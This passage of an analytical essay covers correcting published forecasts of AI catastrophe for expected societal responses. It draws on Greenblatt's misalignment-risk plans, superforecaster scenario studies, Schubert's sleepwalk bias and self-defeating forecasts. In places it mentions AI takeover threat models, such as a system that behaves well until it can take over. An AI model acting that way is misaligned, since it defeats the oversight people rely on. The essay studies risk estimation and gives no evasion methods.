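| Thinks a response is 80% likely and corrects for the difference | 18% |
| Thinks a response is 80% likely and applies the whole discount to the 22% | About 8% |
| Repeats the no-effort figure as a forecast | 50% |

The reader who gets 8% calculates that an 80% chance of a response cuts the risk from 50% to 18%, or 36% of its original size, and then takes 36% of 22%. This reader is only slightly more hopeful than Christiano but has cut Christiano's estimate by almost two thirds. The result is also lower than 10%, so it fails the test.

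In Christiano's restated view, the forecast comparable to the 50% is 15%. If *a* is still 10%, his implied *q* is 87.5%. A reader who thinks a response is 80% likely still arrives at 18%, but this now raises Christiano's estimate, because the reader thinks a response is less likely than he does. Someone who compares figures for different outcomes can therefore adjust in the wrong direction.

The result also depends on the 10%, which nobody published. Keeping the first pair of figures and varying a gives:

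| Assumed risk with a response | Implied chance of a response | Estimate of a reader who thinks it 80% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 10% |
| 10% | 70% | 18% |
| 15% | 80% | 22% |
| 20% | 93% | 26% |

A forecaster might publish the same two numbers whether they expect a weak response that is almost certain to come or a very effective one that may never come. Readers who want to adjust those numbers have to choose between these interpretations, and Christiano's reasons don't show which is better.

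### More than two futures

Responses come in degrees, and the correction extends to any number of them. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the risks at each level of response, w₁, w₂ and so on are the forecaster's probabilities for those levels, and w₁′, w₂′ and so on are the reader's, then

P′ = P + (w₁′ − w₁)r₁ + (w₂′ − w₂)r₂ + …

The probabilities have to add up to 100%, so a reader who makes one level more likely has to make another less likely.

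*A model based approach to AI existential risk* discusses how to estimate the chance of large-scale damage in an argument like Carlsmith's. The forecaster has to consider worlds where aligned systems already help with defence, worlds where warning shots have led to strong responses, worlds where a misaligned system becomes powerful too quickly for anyone to respond, and worlds where AI develops slowly but every system is misaligned. The forecaster then has to weight the danger in each world by that world's probability, which the article calls challenging.

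In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had seven superforecasters do something similar for extinction, defined as the human population falling below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. The researchers combined four possible events, such as AI developers having to shut down an expensive system that was seeking power, into 16 scenarios that covered every possibility. Each superforecaster gave every scenario a probability and estimated the risk of extinction if it happened. The researchers made sure the probabilities added up to 100% and showed the superforecasters the overall risk their answers implied.

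Two of the seven had raised their plain estimates since a survey the previous July, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues say the cause may have been either events in the intervening months or the exercise of thinking through the scenarios. If it was the exercise, these two had not fully averaged over the possible futures when they first gave a number, even though superforecasters are more practised at this than almost anyone. A reader who suspects that a forecast leaves something out may therefore be right, but both of these forecasters revised their estimates upward.

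### Greenblatt's five levels of political will

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt sorts possible futures by how much political will there is to prevent AI takeover. He is a researcher at Redwood Research, which mostly works on reducing that risk.

| Plan | Who acts | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, in strong cooperation | 10 years |
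| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | Its lead of 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | Limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of takeover run from 7% under Plan A, a very strong response, to 75% under Plan E, which assumes no effort. Neither figure is his overall forecast. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation with Shlegeris, he put the chance of takeover by misaligned AI at about 35%, "just unconditional". Judging by what the two men say about how long they had worked together, they recorded it around the middle of 2025, a few months before the post, so the figures should be roughly comparable.

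If the 35% is an average over the five levels, the two extreme figures limit the probabilities he could have given Plan A and Plan E. Every level carries a risk of at least 7%, so if Plan E has probability w, the average is at least (7 + 68w)%. An average of 35% therefore leaves Plan E with at most a 41% chance. Similarly, no level carries a risk above 75%, so Plan A has at most a 59% chance.

The gap in risk between the best and worst plans also limits how much shifting probability between them can change the average. A reader who thinks Greenblatt underestimates political will might move ten percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A. That lowers the average by 6.8 points, to about 28%, which is the largest reduction a ten-point shift can produce. Moving the points from one plan to the next would usually lower it by much less. To halve his estimate, a reader would have to move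 at least 26 points, even if all of them went from Plan E to Plan A. Expecting governments to take this more seriously by then isn't enough to justify a change that large, because the average already includes Plans A and B.

Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work on making Plans C and D go better, so he presumably doesn't rely on governments giving safety work several more years. A reader with good reason to expect a treaty could still disagree with him, move a lot of probability to Plan A, and end up with a much lower estimate.

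He also gave a 50% chance that AI development would go catastrophically wrong in any way. That includes the 35% for AI takeover, plus outcomes such as an authoritarian takeover by people. The risks for the five plans don't cover those other outcomes, so a reader can't adjust the 50% by the same amount. A government with enough control over AI to carry out Plan B might make AI takeover less likely but a seizure of power by its own leaders more likely. The 35% could then fall while the other 15 points rose.

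### When only the forecast is known

Most people publish P and nothing else. A reader can then work with proportions. Let e be the share of the risk that a response would remove, so that a = (1 − e)b. The unknown b cancels out:

P′ / P = (1 − q′e) / (1 − qe)

A reader who sees a published estimate of 10% might think that a response is 70% likely and would halve the risk. The reader's adjusted estimate should be 6.5% if the forecaster ignored the possibility of a response, 8.7% if the forecaster gave it a 50% chance, and 11.8% if the forecaster was more hopeful than the reader and gave it a 90% chance.

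A reader who knows nothing about q has no reason to pick one of these over the others. The forecaster has probably read the same news and may be too hopeful or not hopeful enough. Without evidence about what the forecaster assumed, the best guess is that both expect roughly the same response, so the estimate should stay at 10%. The reader's confidence that laws will come is evidence about q′, and it justifies an adjustment only when combined with evidence that q is lower.

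Evidence of that kind may be weak, as it is for the AI researchers who answered AI Impacts' unqualified question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Suppose the same reader thinks there is a 70% chance that a researcher who wrote 10% had already allowed for the response, with about the weight it deserves, and a 30% chance that the researcher imagined nobody responding. The estimate should then be

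0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 6.5% ≈ 9%

A reader who seriously doubts how the researcher understood the question therefore has reason to lower the estimate by only about one percentage point. To lower it much further, the reader would have to think the response far more effective or be nearly sure that the researcher left it out.

Forecasters could save readers this guesswork by making predictions that are explicitly conditional on how society responds, as *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends. Its example is climate change, where the direst predictions will probably not come true, largely because scientists' warnings led to regulation and investment in green technology. Scientists worry that if their predictions allowed for these efforts, people would relax and stop the efforts. They could warn people and still be accurate by stating the risk without a response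 separately from their forecast. For AI, publishing both would give readers b as well as P, but not the risk with a response.

### Several discounts for one cause

Readers often have more than one reason for hope and lower the estimate separately for each. This can go wrong even if they start from a genuine no-effort figure, which doesn't yet account for any of those reasons.

Suppose the risk without any response is 40%. Public alarm has a 50% chance of breaking out. If it does, governments will pass safety laws and fund much more safety research, and the laws and the research will each halve the remaining risk. If it doesn't, neither will happen. The risk is 10% with alarm and 40% without it, so the forecast is 25%.

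Suppose a reader considers the laws and the research separately. Each has a 50% chance of halving the risk, so the reader takes a quarter off the estimate for each and gets 22.5%. This calculation assumes that either could happen without the other, but they come together or not at all. If the reader then takes off another quarter because the public may become alarmed, the estimate falls to about 17%. This last discount is unjustified, because alarm reduces the risk only by bringing about the laws and the research.

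The error grows with the number of discounts. Ten discounts of a quarter each would reduce any estimate to about a twentieth of its original size, and it isn't hard to think of ten hopeful developments that all depend on governments becoming worried.

Two measures can also overlap by preventing the same accidents. If a law requires companies to run deception tests they would have run anyway, the law and the voluntary tests together achieve little more than either alone. It is safer to describe a few complete futures, such as one with alarm and one without, and estimate the risk in each as a whole. Anyone who prefers to multiply discounts should ask how much each one would still reduce the risk if all the earlier ones had already taken effect.

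### Changes that raise the risk

The same correction works for harmful changes, except that the risk is higher with the change than without it. For example, the superforecasters in *Conditional Trees* gave a 2.82% chance to a future in which two things happen. By 2030, a panel of experts concludes that pathogens capable of causing extinction will soon be feasible at fairly low cost. By 2050, AI systems kill more than a million people without anyone intending it, and experts judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of similar events. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 6.21% in that future and 0.94% overall, which implies about 0.79% across all other futures.

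A reader who thinks this bad future has a 10% chance should add the difference in probability multiplied by the difference in risk:

0.94% + (0.10 − 0.0282) × (6.21% − 0.79%) ≈ 1.3%

A reader who worries about such a future and uses the 6.21% itself would be treating that future as certain, though they consider it 10% likely. A person who adopts Greenblatt's 7% treats international cooperation as certain in the same way.

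Readers who adjust only for hopeful changes will end up with estimates that are too low, even if every adjustment is correct. If a reader expects both more regulation and more racing between companies than the forecaster did, the two corrections may roughly cancel out. They are also not independent, since countries racing each other are less likely to sign a treaty.

### When danger brings its own response

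So far, a and b have been the risks with and without a response, as if the response were unrelated to the danger. But people are more likely to act when they can see that something is wrong, so the futures in which nobody responds may mostly be ones where there was little to respond to.

To see how much this matters, suppose there are 200 equally likely futures. In half of them, AI is very dangerous, and visibly so. In the other half, it is fairly safe. A response cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 30% in the dangerous futures and from 10% to 5% in the safer ones.

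| | Futures with a response | Catastrophes among them | Futures without a response | Catastrophes among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI | 90 | 27 | 10 | 8 |
| Fairly safe AI | 20 | 1 | 80 | 8 |
| All futures | 110 | 28 | 90 | 16 |

Catastrophe occurs in 44 of the 200 futures, so the forecast is 22%. A response helps in both kinds of future, but catastrophe is still more common in futures with a response (25%) than in futures without one (18%) because responses happen mostly where AI is dangerous.

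If nobody could respond in any of the futures, there would be 90 catastrophes, a risk of 45%. Among only the futures where nobody does respond, the risk is 18%. "The risk without a response" can mean either, but only the first can be used to measure how much people's efforts reduce the risk. Christiano's no-effort figure has to be the first kind, because he was imagining what would happen if people made no effort, however dangerous AI turned out to be.

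The numbers a reader should use depend on why they expect more of a response. A reader who thinks governments never ignore a visible danger should assume a response in the ten dangerous futures that currently have none. Those ten would then contain 3 catastrophes instead of 8, and the forecast would fall from 22% to 19.5%. But a reader who expects more of a response only because they think AI will probably turn out to be dangerous should count more of the futures in the table as dangerous, which would raise the forecast.

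This also changes what q means when it is worked out from published figures. If people responded in every future, there would be 35 catastrophes, so a is 17.5%. With b at 45% and P at 22%, the formula gives a q of 84%, although people respond in only 55% of futures. The 84% is the share of the possible reduction that the forecast already includes. It is higher than the chance of a response because people respond where it does most good. For the same reason, the 70% worked out for Christiano may not be the probability he gave to a response. The correction still works if the reader's q′ is also a share of the possible reduction, but comparing the 70% with a reader's probability that governments will act could be misleading.

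Danger can also be hard to see. Suppose people respond in only 20 of the dangerous futures, because AI systems behave well until it is too late, but in 90 of the safe ones, because harmless faults scare them. The chance of a response is still 55%, but the forecast is now 38%. So two people can agree on how likely a response is and how much it would help in each kind of future, yet disagree widely about the risk.

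Real forecasts show the same ambiguity. McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed experts who were highly concerned about AI and whose average estimate for extinction by 2100 was 17%. One question was about a warning shot by 2030 in which AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money. The five experts who considered it would raise their estimates by a factor of 1.9 on average if it happened. The event would show that AI was already taking power from people, and this bad news may outweigh any good done by the reaction to it, so the increase doesn't mean the experts thought the reaction would do harm.

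The Forecasting Research Institute has said that the 11 concerned participants in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, some of whom also took part in the survey of experts, answered differently. They would become less worried about catastrophe after a series of escalating warning shots that killed large numbers of people or did great damage, mostly because they expected leaders and the public to take the risk more seriously. The institute suggested that the kind of warning each group considered may explain the difference, but also that the samples are too small to show much.

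An even larger effect in *Conditional Trees* is harder still to interpret. Five experts would raise their estimates by a factor of 4.2 on average if, by 2070, spending on computing power for AI were high, experts agreed that alignment was very difficult, and politicians paid too little attention to AI safety. Supposing that alignment is very difficult would raise their estimates no matter what politicians did, so this result doesn't show that political attention can cut the risk to a quarter. To measure the effect of attention, someone would have to ask for the risk with and without it while keeping the difficulty of alignment the same.

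### Two attempts at discounting

In an essay sceptical of high estimates of AI risk, the forecaster Nuño Sempere said he distrusted long chains of argument built on vague concepts. One reply was that people's estimates already reflect such doubts. If so, a reader who lowers the estimates because of Sempere's doubts counts those doubts twice.

The reply can't be true of every estimate. Shah, Lifland and Siegmann deliberately left out one common reason for doubt, that other well-informed people disagree. Carlsmith later lowered his estimate somewhat for that reason. Sempere could also accept that forecasters had considered the chance that their arguments were flawed, and still think they greatly underestimated it. To settle the matter for a particular estimate, the forecaster would have to state how likely the argument is to fail and what the risk would be if it did.

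The doubts are also about whether the argument for danger is sound. So even if the reply is correct, we still don't know whether the same estimates allow for new laws or better safety methods. A forecaster could be very sceptical of the argument and still imagine AGI arriving under today's laws and safety methods.

In the other case, a blogger assigned probabilities to 11 claims that would each count against catastrophe, and from these estimated in 2025 that AI had a 37.5% chance of dooming humanity. He then multiplied this by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters were unworried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials seemed unworried too. This reduced his estimate to 3.38%. In 2026 he called this method completely wrong and raised his estimate to 17.42%.

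He gave reasons other than double counting. He decided that failed prophecies by cranks and zealots were a poor comparison for warnings from leading scientists, and that nobody could have observed an earlier human extinction. He also thought he had trusted insiders too much, because people in government and industry can miss a danger, or see it and carry on.

Yet the original calculation did include some double counting. One of his reasons for the factor of 0.75 was that humanity is good at avoiding dangers and inventing its way out of problems. His 11 claims already accounted for that hope by including a 20% chance that people would detect a misaligned AGI and stop it from taking over, and another 20% chance that they could solve how to align superintelligent AI. But removing the factor altogether would only have raised his result from 3.38% to 4.5%, so this mistake explains little of the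 change.

Two of the factors also relied on overlapping evidence. The superforecasters, whose estimates came from a study in the spring of 2023, would have known that earlier predictions of doom had failed, and presumably lowered their estimates somewhat for that reason. By multiplying the factors of 0.75 and 0.2 as if they were independent, he may have counted the same evidence twice. The factor of 0.2 accounted for most of the reduction, and he didn't know how much of the superforecasters' optimism came from expecting a response that his own claims already covered.

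His new method instead takes a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on the superforecasters' estimate and 40% on his own updated figure of 42.22%. This is less prone to double counting because each number is meant to be a complete forecast that includes whatever response its author expects. The average also can't fall below the lower of the two numbers, no matter how many reasons for optimism both forecasts include. However, he combined estimates of different events: the superforecasters' 0.88% was for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, while his own figure was for the doom of humanity as a whole.

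## Whether forecasters underrate people's reactions to danger

A forecaster can allow for people's response to a danger and still give it too little weight. Stefan Schubert (2016) argues in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* that people who predict disasters tend to make this mistake, imagining that everyone else will sleepwalk into them. If he is right, readers have some reason to lower even estimates of AI catastrophe that already include a response.

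### Schubert's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. People who predict a disaster often underestimate how much others will do to avert it.
2. When disaster threatens, people often act with enough determination and ingenuity to prevent it.
3. Predictions of disaster therefore tend to be too pessimistic.
4. This "sleepwalk bias" seems common, so people who estimate existential risk probably have it too, which is a reason to worry somewhat less than they do.

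Schubert's examples are Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a bloody revolution, predictions of environmental disaster and resource shortages, and the year-2000 computer problem. He thinks the bias has two main causes: extending a trend is easier than working out what people will do to break it, and people often confuse predictions with warnings.

The fourth step is the weakest. Schubert grants that people who work on existential risk have thought about it a lot and may have overcome the bias, or even overcorrected for it. Ord, for example, expects people's efforts to halve the total risk, though he could still be underestimating their effect.

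Underrating how well a response works can matter more than underrating how likely it is. Suppose a forecaster starts with a risk of 13.3% and gives even odds to a response that would halve it, which yields an estimate of 10%. If the response was certain, the estimate should have been 6.7%. If it was certain and would also remove nine-tenths of the risk, the estimate should have been 1.3%. Schubert's examples are about people who did more than others expected, and they don't show how effective a response to AI would be.

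### Warnings and predictions

Schubert thinks people often conflate warnings with predictions. A warning describes what will happen unless somebody acts, as a no-effort estimate does, while a prediction, in his sense, is what the speaker would bet on.

Rochberg (1967), in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, noted that "If A isn't done, then B will happen" is often shorthand for a weaker claim. The speaker may mean only that B is more likely without A, or may think that A will almost certainly be done. Another may think that B will probably happen even if A is done. Someone who says that AI will take over unless governments sign a treaty could therefore have a p(doom) of 2% or 90%.

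Schubert also suggests why people might choose to predict a disaster unconditionally instead of warning of what will happen if nobody acts. Everybody knows that somebody will act, so the warning isn't very alarming. An unconditional prediction is more likely to change what people do, which gives worried people a motive to overstate the risk.

Their audience may see through this. Rochberg imagines a basketball coach whose team is favoured by 8 points but who tells his players they will win by 15. The players know he wants them to feel confident, so they subtract 5 to 10 points and end up near the original 8. Readers of AI forecasts can make the same kind of adjustment, but if they assume that every frightening number is a tactic, they will wrongly mark down an honest estimate of 10%.

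### Was disaster averted, or never likely?

A disaster that didn't happen is evidence of sleepwalk bias only if it would have happened without people's efforts. The year-2000 problem shows how hard this is to establish. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared the programs would fail when 99 became 00. Preparing cost an estimated US$300 billion, according to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, and the date passed with little more than minor problems.

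Sceptics pointed out that South Korea, Russia and many small businesses had done little to prepare for Y2K yet escaped serious trouble, which suggests there was never much danger. According to The Conversation, software patches went out worldwide and protected even people who had made no preparations. If so, comparing those who prepared with those who didn't gives little evidence of what would have happened if nobody had prepared. A columnist in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM suspected that 99% of the money spent on repairs was well spent, but this was one insider's impression.

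A third possibility is that people wait for failures and then repair them. The economist John Quiggin, who correctly predicted that the Y2K bug would cause few critical problems anywhere, describes this in *Y2K*. He writes that programmers in large organisations remember a huge effort that fixed plenty of bugs, while small businesses and schools found the problem too hard and waited to repair whatever broke. Waiting seems to have worked well enough. But it only works if people can survive and undo the failures, which they couldn't do if an AI system caused human extinction.

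If preparation averted a disaster in 2000, forecasters who expected chaos underrated people, as Schubert says. If the year-2000 bugs were mostly harmless, those forecasters were wrong about the technology, which might be a reason to distrust predictions of technological disaster in general but isn't evidence of sleepwalk bias. A reader who lowers an AI estimate because experts exaggerated the year-2000 problem, and then lowers it again because people solved that problem, is relying on competing explanations.

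A commenter on Schubert's post quoted a "law" by the cartoonist Scott Adams that humanity finds a way to avoid any slow-moving disaster it can see coming. In Adams's account, Malthus predicted that the world would run out of food, and people improved their farming instead. Another commenter objected that Malthus had only said what would happen if the population grew without limit, and had said that this didn't have to happen. On that reading, Malthus gave a warning, and the absence of worldwide famine doesn't prove him wrong.

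It's also unclear how much of the improvement in farming was a response to the danger. Farmers want bigger harvests whether or not anyone predicts a famine. Rochberg's equation for the world's food supply per person separates the progress that would happen anyway from the progress that predictions of famine bring about. He thought it reasonable to assume that such predictions encourage research, but he didn't estimate the size of either effect. Anyone who assumed that farming wouldn't improve was wrong, but only the second kind of progress is a reaction to the danger.

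Adams's other examples are no clearer. He counts nuclear war as a disaster avoided, though he admits the world has come close to it a few times. A commenter replied that the Cold War ended because the Soviet Union collapsed unexpectedly and peacefully, which is hardly an example of people foreseeing a disaster and averting it. Even Schubert's Marx example is mixed. Governments in much of Western Europe made concessions to workers and avoided the revolution Marx expected, but Russia had one in 1917.

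### When people did sleepwalk

One commenter answered Schubert with a list of disasters that people had time to prevent or limit. European diplomats had more than a month to stop the First World War. The crew of the Titanic had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats. Hitler's generals had decided that Germany must never again fight on two fronts, but Germany then invaded the Soviet Union while still at war with Britain. Before the 2008 financial crisis, traders could take reckless risks because they could assume that the monetary authorities knew how to prevent recessions.

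Schubert replied that he had claimed only that people sleepwalk into disasters less often than others expect, not that they never do. An example therefore counts against him only if people responded to a danger worse than others had predicted. The traders are a good counterexample if they did expect the authorities to prevent a crisis. The Titanic is a weaker one unless somebody had predicted that the crew would fill the lifeboats.

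A proper test of this bias would need a representative sample of old predictions, including those that wrongly expected people to act. A commenter proposed this but thought it would be hard. Even sorting the cases is difficult, since the commenters disagreed about whether climate change was a disaster that had already happened. Without such a sample, the evidence for the bias is a handful of memorable cases, and people may remember wrong predictions of disaster better than wrong predictions of safety.

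In another reply, Schubert called sleepwalk bias a pro tanto consideration, meaning a reason that other reasons can outweigh. He accepted that stronger considerations might show people are too optimistic about existential risk overall. He also warned against using the bias as an excuse to do less about these risks, because optimistic predictions can also be self-defeating.

Covid-19 shows that a response to danger can be strong but brief. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Governments restricted daily life on a scale that few people would have thought possible, and companies produced effective vaccines within a year. Preparing for the next pandemic attracted much less money. In 2021, an independent panel set up by the G20 called for at least $15 billion a year in additional international funding. The Pandemic Fund,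 which opened at the World Bank the following year, had raised only about $2 billion by the end of 2023. The White House proposed a $65 billion preparedness plan in September 2021, but Congress never funded it as proposed.

The Pandemic Fund is only one of several funding channels, and countries also spend at home, so these figures don't measure the whole shortfall. But anyone who predicted in 2020 that so many deaths would make governments put prevention first for years was probably too hopeful. After a serious AI accident, governments might likewise act quickly against the system that caused it and then lose interest before AGI arrives.

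### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A published estimate can prompt part of the response to the danger. If a high estimate frightens governments into acting, the risk falls and the estimate turns out to be too high, making it a self-defeating forecast. The sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite, a self-fulfilling prophecy, in 1948. For example, a rumour that a bank will fail can make customers withdraw their money and so ruin the bank.

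The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public predictions can defeat themselves (Perdomo 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a 1954 paper on election polls, showed that this doesn't follow. A forecaster who knows how people will react to a prediction can look for a figure that will be correct after they react to it.

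Suppose a forecaster publishes a risk of F percent, people react, and the risk after their reaction is

R(F) = 30 − F/2

If a forecaster publishes a risk of 30%, people do enough to lower it to 15%, so the forecast is twice the actual risk. Publishing 10% leaves the risk at 25%. But if the forecaster publishes 20%, the risk is also 20%, and the forecast is accurate.

Such a figure always exists if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the published figure never makes the risk jump. The risk after publishing 0% can't be below 0%, and the risk after publishing 100% can't be above 100%. A graph of the risk against the published figure therefore starts on or above the line where the two are equal and ends on or below it, so it must meet that line somewhere. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a more general form of this idea.

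If people's reaction changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no figure that stays correct once it is published. Suppose governments will sign a treaty if the published risk is at least 15% and do nothing otherwise, and that the true risk is 5% with the treaty and 20% without it. Publishing 15% or more makes the true risk 5%, and publishing anything lower leaves it at 20%, so every figure the forecaster could publish is wrong.

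This problem largely disappears if nobody knows exactly what would persuade governments. Suppose the chance of a treaty rises steadily from zero when the published risk is 10% to certainty when it is 20%. Publishing 14% then gives the treaty a 40% chance, and the risk is

0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%

A commenter on *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* pointed out that the theorem still applies when the published number is a probability. Nobody knows how governments would react to a particular estimate of AI risk, so some estimate would probably stay true after it was published.

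Finding the correct figure is harder, because repeated correction doesn't always lead to it. In the first example, a forecaster who starts at 30% and keeps correcting for people's reaction will publish 15%, 22.5% and 18.75%, approaching 20%. If people reacted four times as strongly, with R(F) = 60 − 2F for published figures up to 30%, then 20% would still be correct, but a forecaster who started at 21% would move to 18%, 24% and 12%, getting further away each time. *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani's reply to the philosopher Roger Buck, explains that he had mistaken their theorem for a claim about forecasters who reach the correct figure by repeated correction.

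Later work limited the result in other ways. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) set out to refute Simon's argument. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model has to know how far people will believe the forecast, which means a correct figure could exist without anyone being able to find it.

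Perdomo's partial solution to jumps is to choose the forecast at random. In the treaty example, a forecaster could publish 15% a third of the time and a figure just below 15% otherwise. The treaty would then follow in a third of cases, and the average risk would be 15%, which matches the forecasts. Randomizing makes sense for someone who publishes many forecasts and can observe the results, such as a hospital predicting heart disease. It doesn't help much with the arrival of AGI, which happens once.

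Perdomo also shows that an accurate forecast can still be undesirable. The treaty example has the same problem. Publishing 20% would be inaccurate, but it would lead to the treaty and cut the risk to 5%, so someone who cared more about survival than accuracy would publish it. This is Schubert's motive for predicting a disaster instead of warning of one.

A frightening forecast could also help make itself true by raising the risk. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. A driver who avoids a road because she expects everyone else to take it is a hermit. A customer who joins a run on a bank is a tracker, and so is an AI company that takes precautions only while its competitors do. If a high published estimate convinces the company that its competitors are reckless, it may drop its own precautions.

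Most individual estimates probably have too little influence for any of this to matter. Rochberg cites a review of election research that found no evidence that publishing polls or early results had a large net effect on the outcome, though it couldn't rule out small ones. One more published p(doom) is unlikely to influence governments more than a poll influences voters, but many warnings together might. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in public forecasting, as in private forecasting, is working out what will happen.

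### Dangers that are fast, hidden or impossible to survive

After the discussion in the comments, Schubert added five conditions under which people are more likely to sleepwalk. The year-2000 problem met hardly any of them:

| People are more likely to sleepwalk if | Schubert's examples | The year-2000 problem |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe arrives too fast for them to react | None given | Everyone knew the date years ahead |
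| They can't easily tell whether it will happen | The financial crisis, possibly AGI | Programmers could test their systems |
| More immediate concerns crowd it out | Climate change | The deadline was close, and the systems ran the business |
| Conflict or free-riding gets in the way | The First World War, climate change | Each organisation gained by fixing its own systems |
| The problem is technically harder than it first seemed | None given | The repairs were laborious but familiar |

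AGI may meet most of these conditions. Schubert mentions it only under the second condition, but nobody knows when AGI will arrive, companies and countries are competing to build it, and researchers disagree about how hard it will be to align. Shah concedes that a system might behave well until it can take over, which would also give people little to react to.

Schubert guesses that forecasters don't distinguish enough between different kinds of danger, so their predictions of inaction vary less than actual inaction does. They would then underestimate the response to slow, visible dangers and overestimate the response to fast, hidden ones. He still thinks underestimation is more common. But if he is right, readers shouldn't apply the same discount to every estimate. Someone who fears a series of increasingly serious AI accidents may well be underestimating how strongly people would respond,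 while someone who fears a sudden takeover by a system that had seemed safe may be overestimating it.

The historical record also leaves out the worst failures. Suppose humanity faces ten dangers, each with a 10% chance of causing extinction. It survives all ten about 35% of the time, and historians then find ten successes and no failures. If each danger had carried a 1% chance instead, humanity would have survived about 90% of the time, and historians would find the same record. They can't tell how large the dangers were by counting the extinctions that people avoided. Philosophers disagree about whether survival itself is evidence that the dangers were smaller.

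Wars, pandemics and financial crises are better evidence, because people survive to record both the failures and the successes in preventing them. But people learn from such disasters. Ships started carrying enough lifeboats after the Titanic sank, whereas humanity would have to respond well enough the first time to an AI system capable of causing extinction.

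## How much of the disagreement comes from the years before AGI

Two people who expect the same laws, safety research and public alarm can still give very different estimates of AI catastrophe, because they may disagree only about how dangerous AI would be without them. Measuring how much of a disagreement comes from the years before AGI therefore requires separating what each person expects people to do from how hard each thinks the problem is.

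### Splitting the gap between two forecasts

A forecast depends on the risk without a response (b), the chance of a response (q) and the risk if there is one (a). Ben, an invented forecaster, puts these at 50%, 70% and 10%, so his forecast is 22%. The next three rows each change one of his inputs. Anna, in the last row, differs from him on two inputs.

| Forecaster | Risk without a response | Chance of a response | Risk with a response | Forecast |
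|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 50% | 70% | 10% | 22% |
| Ben, if he thought a response less likely | 50% | 20% | 10% | 42% |
| Ben, if he thought a response less effective | 50% | 70% | 40% | 43% |
| Ben, if he thought AI more dangerous | 95% | 70% | 10% | 35.5% |
| Anna | 95% | 20% | 10% | 78% |

Anna's forecast is 56 points higher than Ben's. How much of that gap comes from their disagreement about the response depends on which of Ben's views Anna adopts first. If she started with his view of how likely a response is, her forecast would fall by 42.5 points to 35.5%, closing about three-quarters of the gap. If she started with his view of the danger, her forecast would fall to 42%, and only the remaining 20 points, about a third of the gap, would be due to the response.

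Neither order is more correct. A response removes 85 points of risk if Anna is right about the danger and 40 points if Ben is. They differ by 50 percentage points on how likely a response is, so that disagreement changes the risk estimate by 42.5 points under Anna's view of the danger and 20 points under Ben's. The 22.5-point difference between those results exists only because Anna and Ben disagree about both the danger and the likelihood of a response.

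The average of the two orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value, assigns 31.25 points, or 56% of the gap, to the response. This treats both factors evenly, but it is still a convention. Anyone who attributes a share of a disagreement to the years before AGI has chosen an order or a way of averaging, and should state that choice.

### Christiano's 50% and another writer's 95%

Christiano gave a 50% chance of AI takeover without any policy effort, in reply to someone who put the risk at 95% or more if AI governance was nonexistent or mostly ineffective. Both figures leave out any successful effort by governments, so different hopes about governments can't explain the gap of at least 45 points, which comes mostly from disagreement about technical difficulty.

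The other writer thought disaster was close to inevitable without radical social change, because building transformative AI seemed somewhat easier than aligning it. Christiano was far less certain and had not yet found a persuasive argument that takeover was a strong default. The 95% is conditional on whatever people try being insufficient, which raises the figure, but Christiano thought the two numbers showed a real disagreement.

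Christiano suggested that someone confident that the problem was real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover probabilities, which would raise his 22% forecast to 44%. Doubling changes only the assumed initial risk and keeps his view that people's efforts will remove a little over half of it. Someone who starts from 95% and forecasts far more than 44% must therefore also expect less from those efforts than he does.

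The other writer did expect less, but gave no number. The world's reaction to Covid-19 and the race between AI companies had made them much more pessimistic, while some reactions to an open letter about AI and a TIME article had made them slightly more hopeful.

But the pessimism about governments was partly technical too. The writer was fairly confident that a small team would eventually, and maybe within a few years, be able to build superintelligence in secret without massive resources. Preventing that would take enormous and draconian measures, which governments didn't seem likely to adopt. If aligning such a system were only slightly harder than building it, a much smaller intervention might be enough. A belief about technology can therefore raise b and lower q, because it raises the standard a response has to meet. Two people may agree about which laws governments will pass and still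 disagree about whether those laws count as a response.

### A quiet arrival or an economic boom

People also disagree about how much will change before AGI because they expect AI to affect different parts of the world first. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, sketches several possible sequences. In one, which it calls a silent intelligence explosion, AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough causes AI research to accelerate rapidly. AGI then arrives in a world much like today's, with mostly the same institutions making the decisions.

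The world may change little before AGI, because progress towards AGI may be too fast or too sudden for other technologies to develop and spread first. A forecaster who believes this should expect few new laws and little public pressure before AGI. In that case, people can mostly just prepare to automate safety research or to coordinate a slowdown during the critical period, for example.

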